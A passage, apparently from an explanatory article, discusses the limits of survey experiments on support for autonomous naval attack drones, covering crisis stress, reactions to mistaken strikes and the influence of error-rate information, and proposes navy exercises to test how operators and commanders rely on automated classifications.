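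War also adds pressures that a questionnaire cannot reproduce. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not recreate the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data while they believed they were under attack, a strain that West Point cadets earning a little course credit did not face. Stress might make operators accept the software's answer to save time, or make them distrust it after one visible failure. The experiments do not show which is more likely.

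Public support based on a low error rate could fall quickly after drones mistakenly sink a civilian ship, even if they had performed exactly as the tests predicted. Respondents in the American study read about a risk to unnamed civilians, and they might react differently to an attack on a particular ferry with several hundred passengers. No study described here measured opinion before and after a real mistaken attack.

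The studies probably show what changes opinion more reliably than they show how many people would support a weapon in a particular war. Information about risk had similar effects in four countries, so it probably has some effect elsewhere. But the share who chose the autonomous drone without that information, 7%, depended on the scenario and on the commander's other options.

Exercises could give a navy better evidence about its own people. It could show operators real sensor recordings, add some wrong classifications to the software's answers, and count how many the operators approved after a night without sleep. It could also give several groups of commanders the same invasion plan with different false-attack rates, and compare the areas and time limits in the orders they wrote. If commanders given a rate of 2% chose the same area as those given 0.2%, the navy would know before a war that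 its test results were not affecting the orders.
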